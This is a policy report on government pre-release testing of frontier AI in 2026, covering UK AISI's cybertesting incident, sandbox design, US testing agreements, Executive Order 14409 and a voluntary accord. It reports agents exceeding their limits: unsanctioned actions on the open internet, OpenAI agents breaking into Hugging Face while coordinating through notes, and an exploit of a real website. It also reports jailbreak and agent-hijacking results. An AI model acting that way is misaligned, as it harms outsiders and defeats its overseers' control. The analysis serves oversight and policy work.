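AISI made the most serious criticism itself, writing in its report that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had reason to revisit it, because its published guidelines already recommended fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. AISI had spent part of the year on a different danger. In March it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for faulty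 settings. Neither project dealt with what an agent might do through a connection that staff had opened for it. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came only four days before the first unsanctioned action at AISI, so the institute had little time to rethink a standard set-up, though it could have suspended a test.

### Realism and containment

A government learns more from a cyber test that closely resembles an attack. A human attacker can download software, look things up and write to people. An agent that can do none of this during a test may score well below what it could achieve for a criminal, but an agent that can write to people can also deceive them. A year before the incident, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had acknowledged the difficulty: "The more capable models become, the harder it is to safely evaluate them."

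Testers can reduce the danger in several ways, most of which make the test less realistic. Cutting the connection altogether is safest, but an agent may then fail only because it lacks a tool. A narrower connection, which lets an agent download approved software but not post messages, would have met the need for which AISI granted access in July. But it would not show whether an agent can persuade a maintainer to accept bad code, which turned out to be one of the more important things to know. Simulating the outside world, as AISI later did for GPT-6 Astra, protects outsiders, but the quality of the results depends on the quality of the simulation.

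Telling an agent to stay within bounds is the easiest precaution, but also the weakest. The agent may disobey, and if it obeys, the test may understate what it could do for someone who gave no such order. Instructions can also be false. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had connected it to the open internet. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, passwords that expire quickly, and emergency shutdowns that staff have rehearsed.

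In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) adopted the same principle, that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. That month, American agencies led by the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, issued voluntary guidance on test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies urge developers to strengthen their sandboxes and stop models escaping. Stronger sandboxes would not have been enough at AISI, because the decision that mattered there was how much of the internet to let the agents use.

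### The developer's decision

A developer that gives a tester a model with reduced safeguards has to trust the tester's honesty and network. AISI chose the set-up in July, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain what their models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) pointed out that the test ran without the cyber safeguards used on the company's general-release models.

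Refusing would not remove the risk, because developers and private testers run the same kind of evaluation. On 29 July, the day after AISI's alert, agents using OpenAI models exploited a real website during a test at Irregular, a private security firm. A faulty setting had given them internet access, and they mistook the site for part of the exercise. Government testers do not look worse than the others on this record. AISI found its problem within three days, whereas Anthropic did not identify its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

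A developer that refused would also lose information. On the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that independent testing helps it validate and understand risks before deployment. It later let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with its filters off.

OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside tests, concentrating on higher-risk ones, and look more closely at requests for internet access and at the conditions under which a test has to stop. In a later statement on Astra, it promised to give outside testers recommended security controls. This is sensible because the developer may know about dangerous behavior in the model that the tester has not yet seen. But a developer that can veto the set-up also gains influence over a test that is supposed to be independent. It would be better for the two sides to agree on the security requirements in advance and leave the tasks and scoring to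 the tester. A developer could also supply the least restricted version of its model only for tests that need it, and keep the cyber filters on for, say, a biology test.

### Governments as targets for theft

An institute that tests unreleased models can also cause harm by failing to secure what it holds. The Star reported that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI would have been an obvious next target for a foreign intelligence service or criminal group that could not get the restricted model from Anthropic.

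The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, raised the same concern about American agencies in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warned that collecting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems creates a potential target for attackers. It also expects companies that take part in the government's voluntary reviews to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, which would add to the information attackers could steal. The report does not cite a case in which this has happened.

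How much a thief could take depends on the form of access. Developers have generally kept closed models' weights to themselves, so a thief would be more likely to get a tester's login, which the developer or the institute could cancel once it noticed the theft. Stolen test records could remain useful even after the theft was noticed. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards helps an attacker until the developer fixes the weakness, and a description of a company's training methods may be useful to a competitor for years.

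Governments and developers have several protections. Confidentiality terms, including those in the American arrangements, restrict what officials may pass on but do not prevent theft. The US order on frontier models directs agencies to strengthen their networks using existing budgets. AISI runs its agents in virtual machines, simulated computers that separate them from the rest of its systems, and the cut in internal access on 28 July showed that it can quickly withdraw models from its staff.

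The July incident is mixed evidence about how well such defences would work against a thief. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff responded fast. But the agents had been acting on the open internet since 25 July, and the alarm was triggered by traffic through an anonymity network, which a careful intruder might avoid as too conspicuous. The controls that AISI introduced in the autumn should also help, because it is harder to smuggle data out through a test machine that can reach only a few approved addresses. They offer less protection against staff who already have permission to read the results.

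## The US institute and its agreements with developers

The US institute does much the same job as AISI and, like AISI, can't stop a company from releasing a model. It is also smaller and less stable. It has had three names since 2023, and at least three people have run it in 2026.

### Three names in three years

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within days the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order. The department placed the institute inside NIST, which develops technical standards and measurement methods but does not regulate companies. The institute's stated job was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could look for new risks. Companies could choose whether to work with the institute, but the order required developers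 of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own safety tests.

Donald Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025 (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The institute survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

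Lutnick also gave CAISI new tasks. It would be the industry's main contact in government for testing, and would test models for "demonstrable" risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them and track international competition. It would also represent the United States abroad against foreign rules the administration considered burdensome.

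The institute's testing changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. The old institute had already tested for cyber and biological risks in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, but it continued to evaluate models. Lutnick added a concern with foreign rivals. Four months earlier, the British government had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but that institute still covered the loss of human control over AI, which Lutnick's list did not mention.

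The institute's third name probably comes from a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its basic job seems unchanged. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's plan to test them before deployment.

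| Name | Period | Stated or reported job |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Standards for safety, security and testing; authentication of AI-generated content; test environments for researchers |
| CAISI | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Industry's main contact for testing; evaluation of "demonstrable" security risks; assessment of foreign AI and international competition |
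| CAISSI | From autumn 2026 | Evaluation of advanced models for safety and capabilities; part of the administration's testing framework |

### What the agreements provide

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within months.

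When Trump revoked Biden's order, the legal requirement to report test results ended, but these memoranda did not depend on the order and stayed in place. They were also easy to change. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda.

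On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though an agreement does not prove that a test took place. Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview a month earlier, and on 4 May news organisations had reported that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models. Axios described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. xAI was not on CEPA's list of companies that had shared unreleased models with Britain.

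The 2026 agreements, like those of 2024, cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This leaves open whether they must do so when CAISI asks.

Testers from other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute set it up in November 2024 with specialists from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health. CAISI convenes the group and deals with the developer, while the other agencies contribute expertise. For example, an Energy Department laboratory can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons that CAISI's staff could not. The drawback is that more people and government networks handle sensitive information about an unreleased model.

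The agreements also support testing in classified environments, though testers cannot publish classified results. Classified testing considerably extends CAISI's role, because Lutnick had put it in charge of unclassified evaluations in June 2025.

CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 16 to 33 audits, with nothing left for research or standards. A test of a few dangerous abilities is narrower than an audit and should cost less, and other agencies lend experts. Even so, five developers that each release several models a year could easily use up the institute's capacity.

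### More than 40 evaluations, mostly unnamed

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. No later total seems to have appeared. The figure is hard to compare with the British one of more than 30 models by October 2025, since an institute may evaluate the same model several times. CAISI's count also includes models at different stages. NIST mentions "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased" but does not say how many evaluations took place before release.

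The public doesn't know which models CAISI tested, what it found or whether the developers changed anything as a result, except in the few cases that the institutes or the developers have described. NIST's announcement also omits terms that would show how strong the agreements are, such as how many days testers get, how much notice a developer has to give and whether testers may see the final version. The announcement is consistent with giving testers either a month with a model without safeguards or three days with a chat window, although the first would be far more useful.

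Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer would not want a competitor to learn from a government list that it had finished a new model. But that reason no longer applies once the model goes on sale. The institute could then publish the model's name, the dates of the test and the kind of access it had, without revealing any results.

### The negotiation with Meta

After the May agreements, Meta was the only leading American developer without an agreement, and The Next Web (2026) described it as "conspicuously outside an arrangement its peers have accepted". On 23 June, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on four unnamed people, that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review.

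Meta did not object in principle. Its spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company shared the goal of American leadership in secure frontier AI and was still settling the details but hoped to sign soon, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements. Two years earlier, when Britain wanted access, a Meta spokesperson had argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules, an argument that would not apply to a request from the US government.

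How the negotiation ended is not publicly known. On 9 July, 16 days after the reports of pressure, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in a public preview. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) covers the model's test scores and price but mentions no government review. In August Meta attended a White House meeting on a new voluntary framework for early government access, according to 高. In September it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That pact concerns internal controls and independent audits, so a company could honour it without giving CAISI a model.

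Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signed testing agreement by early December. Meta may have signed one quietly, or the "details" may have been harder to settle than Brennan expected. Meta's history with open models probably doesn't explain the delay. Government advisers told companies at the August meeting that the new framework would not cover open-weight models for now. That exemption would not apply to Muse Spark, a closed model that developers reach through Meta's own interface.

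The pressure may still have had some effect, since Meta said publicly that it intended to sign. But a company can keep saying so for months without consequence while releasing its models on schedule.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed an order on early access to frontier models, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

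White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Responsibility for designing the classified tests went to the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War, which includes the National Security Agency, while the Commerce Department had only a consulting role.

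White House spokesperson Liz Huston answered that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. This does not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

There is a reasonable case for a short pause in publishing reports, but it had become much weaker by November, when the pause had lasted five months. If the government was about to set a secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, a public report on a model's cyber scores could have helped outsiders guess it. Two agencies might also have published conflicting verdicts on the same model. But White House officials said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, although its details were still under discussion with companies the next day. That month members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press still described the institute as having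 stopped publishing its research.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is limited because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, whereas nobody can use a crash-test score to cause a crash. Evaluators have reason to leave out the method, but the risk is a poor reason to withhold the score. AISI regularly publishes scores for American models without giving attackers instructions.

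### Chinese models and American ones

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. At the end of September 2025, it published a comparison between three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads while working. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. Lutnick said the findings showed that "relying on foreign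 AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Such evaluations continued after the June halt. The joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, so the instruction to stop publishing either did not cover Chinese models or allowed exceptions for them.

One explanation for the difference is that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking for the company's consent or promising it confidentiality. Testing an unreleased American model involves trade secrets, and a developer might stop sharing its models if it expected the institute to publish their faults. This is a good reason to withhold findings before a launch, but a weaker one afterwards, when anyone can buy access to the model. The DeepSeek comparison included scores for American models that were already on sale.

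CAISI's instructions also differ for American and Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to study political censorship in Chinese models and, "as appropriate, publish" the results. An official following the plan closely would therefore publish more about Chinese models, whatever the tests found.

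Security could also justify some of the silence, since the strongest American models are more capable of carrying out attacks than the Chinese ones, and describing their abilities is more sensitive. But AISI has published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which makes it hard to argue that every result has to stay secret. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the government might alter or mute findings in deference to the American technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has altered any. However, a government that wants customers to choose American AI has an obvious interest in publicising its rivals' faults, and Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to do so.

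The DeepSeek findings may still be correct, but readers have little from the same institute to compare them with. In 2024 the institute published its finding that most publicly available jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's new Sonnet. Customers who rely on CAISI's publications would probably not learn of a similar weakness in a current American model.

### Closer to the White House

The institute's leadership has changed repeatedly during this period. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as director, and reportedly forced Burns out after four days. Chris Fall took over, announced the May agreements and resigned within months. The head of NIST has since run the institute as acting director.

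White House officials gained influence over the institute at the same time. Around April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage it, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October. By October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to the people who make decisions on AI.

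On 8 November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the earlier one may describe the same plan at different stages, or the AP may have described an informal version that began before any formal transfer.

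Critics fear that politics will now affect findings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. An informal arrangement makes the problem worse because it leaves no clear record of who requested or approved changes to a report.

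Others think the institute could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. This argument is serious because a body that cannot block a release has influence only if someone powerful listens to it. In November, AISI's directors showed how much direct access to a head of government can achieve. But Burnham published their letter the day after they wrote it, which let everyone else judge the evidence. By contrast, CAISSI's findings would reach the White House while its public reports remained suspended.

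The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement gave no assurance that the institute's staff could publish a finding the administration disliked.

The institute was never fully independent, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. A commerce secretary rewrote its mission in 2025, and White House officials stopped its reports in June 2026, months before the first news of a plan to move its staff. The new arrangement therefore extends existing political control.

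It could still change how developers behave. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A company in such a dispute may be willing to show a model's weaknesses to measurement specialists at NIST, but more guarded if the same findings go straight to officials who can penalise it. So far at least one developer, OpenAI, wants a stronger institute. It called for one in the week before the June halt became public, and has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

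## The 2026 US executive order on early government access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second American route for sharing unreleased models with the government, alongside the institute's agreements. Developers take part voluntarily, as they do under those agreements, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency within the Department of War, has the central role. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It requires agencies to protect their own networks, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Section 3 covers access to frontier models.

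### From 90 days to 30

The administration began considering pre-release reviews in the spring, around the time Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

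By May, the draft order proposed a voluntary scheme that gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump was about to sign the draft on 21 May but changed course hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. This account comes from BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Trump signed the final version in private on 2 June. It set the period at 30 days.

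The only other notable change BGR found was that the signed order routes the agencies' consultation through the commerce secretary, whereas the May draft told them to consult the director of NIST. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that Politico called the shorter review the AI industry's latest victory. But BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing much of it. A commentator quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* saw a surprising win for the administration's safety advocates.

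The text mostly supports Cooksey, since it kept both the secret threshold and the government's role in choosing early users. But the cut to 30 days gave testers up to two months less to design new tests. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just above the EU code's benchmark of 20, while 14 days would have included only about 10.

### What section 3 provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to create two things. The first was a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no figure or example for this threshold. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

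Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The phrase comes immediately after the description of the threshold, and could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean judging models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

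The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, and the partners' early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

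The government's 30 days of exclusive access end when the next trusted partners receive the model. The order refers to these as "other" trusted partners, which makes the government the first. Public release may come weeks or months later, and the order sets no date for it. The Congressional Research Service and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* read the order correctly. Many accounts mistakenly say that the 30 days run up to public release, including Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

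The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for company secrets. These cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, the use and disclosure of what officials learn, and insider risk, such as an official who steals or leaks information. The order leaves the details to the framework. Under its general provisions, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate agreement.

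Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without statutory authority, so the clause conceded little. The clause also does not limit the powers that agencies already have. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and critics have since called the framework voluntary in name only.

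### An imagined model

Suppose a developer has a model almost ready in January 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners on 3 March and to the public on 14 April. If the developer uses every part of the process, the timetable could look like this.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered | How much access the agencies need to find out |
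| 25 January | The NSA director decides that it is | A deadline for the decision, and any appeal |
| 1 February | The government's 30 days begin | Who runs the tests, and whether the safeguards are off |
| February | The two sides choose the trusted partners | Who qualifies, and what happens if the two sides disagree |
| 3 March | The partners receive the model | What happens after an alarming test result |
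| 14 April | The public receives the model | How long the partners' early access should last |

The government gets the model 72 days before the public does. Under the mistaken reading, the government's access would start on 15 March, 12 days after the partners'. The agencies also have to run their benchmark before 25 January, so they need some access before the 30-day period begins.

If the testers find in February that the model can take over a power company's network, the order gives them no authority to block its release. The developer can delay the release, limit it to fewer partners or go ahead as planned. The developer also doesn't have to resubmit the model after changing it between March and April, so the public could receive a version the government never tested.

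### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as those three. Forlini reports that some smaller companies also attended. But according to a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

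The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the text. The companies that agreed to the framework therefore have to rely largely on memory to know what it requires.

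Public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and prefer versions as close to release as possible. Reviewing these versions makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves earlier internal use unreviewed.

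Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, a restriction the order does not mention. The word could also refer to government employees, and outsiders cannot tell which is meant without the framework's text.

The framework leaves out models with open weights, according to Axios and to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told companies that the framework might include these models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary scheme would not reach Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was not "the right tool" for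 Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That argument does not explain why the framework exempts open models from American developers such as Nvidia, which could take part. Testing before release is also especially valuable for open models, because developers can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Companies that work with open weights disagree about whether the exemption helps them. They face fewer obstacles to release, but Nolan found that some worry that customers will choose closed models that appear to have government approval.

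Little more has become known since August. Axios found in September that the final text has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the briefing. The Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force on AI, has since told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of Axios' sources said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one.

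Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that people on both the left and right have demanded the framework's publication. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

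### Criticism and proposed repairs

There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok acknowledges. Keeping the procedure secret is much harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Mitchell reports two defences, national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The second is weak because governments often publish rules that they later revise.

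Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) cites industry sources who said that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Companies that do take part may struggle to follow the rules if most of their engineers lack security clearance.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a model based on export controls. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review. It could also publish a threshold for training compute, as an earlier federal rule did with 10^26 operations. Developers can calculate their compute before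 training starts. But De Mooy warns that companies can arrange their training to stay below the threshold, and that further training with little extra compute can add dangerous abilities. A compute threshold would work better for deciding who should ask for a review than for identifying which models are dangerous.

De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons for a decision and could appeal it, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Because the framework is voluntary, developers can in theory already release a model when the time runs out. A written rule would mainly protect them from informal pressure to wait.

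A second group of objections concerns the NSA. The agency has obvious expertise, since it conducts cyber operations abroad and protects military networks. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that if the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. However, they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would also choose the assessors. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose judgements they would be checking.

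Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, would instead give the work to a civilian agency, whose officials could answer for it in public. Hickok similarly argues that the order should have built on CAISI's existing agreements and created a public standard for evaluations. A civilian agency would still need classified expertise, but CAISI already borrows it from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, so choosing a civilian agency over the NSA would lose less technical skill than it might seem.

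The order's threshold also depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The focus on cyber is understandable, because Mythos Preview had just shown how quickly AI could find software flaws, and an agent's attack on a practice network is relatively easy to score. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements. The August framework may cover more risks than the order, since it reportedly refers to national security risks in general, but outsiders cannot tell without a definition.

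Hickok objects more broadly that the order ignores privacy, civil liberties and public safety. De Mooy adds that testing one model at a time can miss risks that arise when many agents work together. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. According to OpenAI's researchers, whose account Nolan relays, the agents began leaving one another notes, and eventually shared partial attacks and divided up the work. De Mooy would extend the review to the whole system, including the tools and data that agents can reach and the permissions they pass on. That would be more realistic but much harder to finish in 30 days.

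The last major criticism is that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. The government has a sensible reason to help choose them, since a developer might otherwise favour its largest customers over a small water company that urgently needs to repair its systems. But early access is valuable, and officials could use it to reward friends. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access by August, with no published explanation of how they qualified. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which an administration gives one party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other. There is no public evidence of such favouritism, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria.

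The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. An organisation might qualify by operating a power grid or maintaining widely used software, for example. This is probably the easiest fix to adopt, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the secret benchmark.

### The September accord and its auditors

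*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

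The controls cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The accord is therefore broader than the order's threshold, and it applies much earlier than a review shortly before release. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

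The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

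Under the executive order, government testers try to find out what a model can do, whereas an auditor under the accord examines whether the company's controls work. The testers can compare the model's answers with classified information, and they report to officials who may be able to act on a danger. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. A company could therefore pass its audit without learning what government testers would have found with classified information.

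Auditors have advantages too. They could follow a company's work throughout the year, including its internal use of models the government has not yet seen. They could also check whether customers received the version the government tested. But the company pays its auditor and can replace one that is too critical, which it cannot do with a government agency. A company can also meet its December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord sets no date for finishing an audit.

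## US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in summer 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a voluntary review of new models. Before that date, the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Nobody had yet settled how long a review should take or what should happen after a bad result, so officials and companies negotiated these terms separately for each model.

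### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 has filters that block risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and went first to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had set up Glasswing in April to let selected companies and agencies use its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

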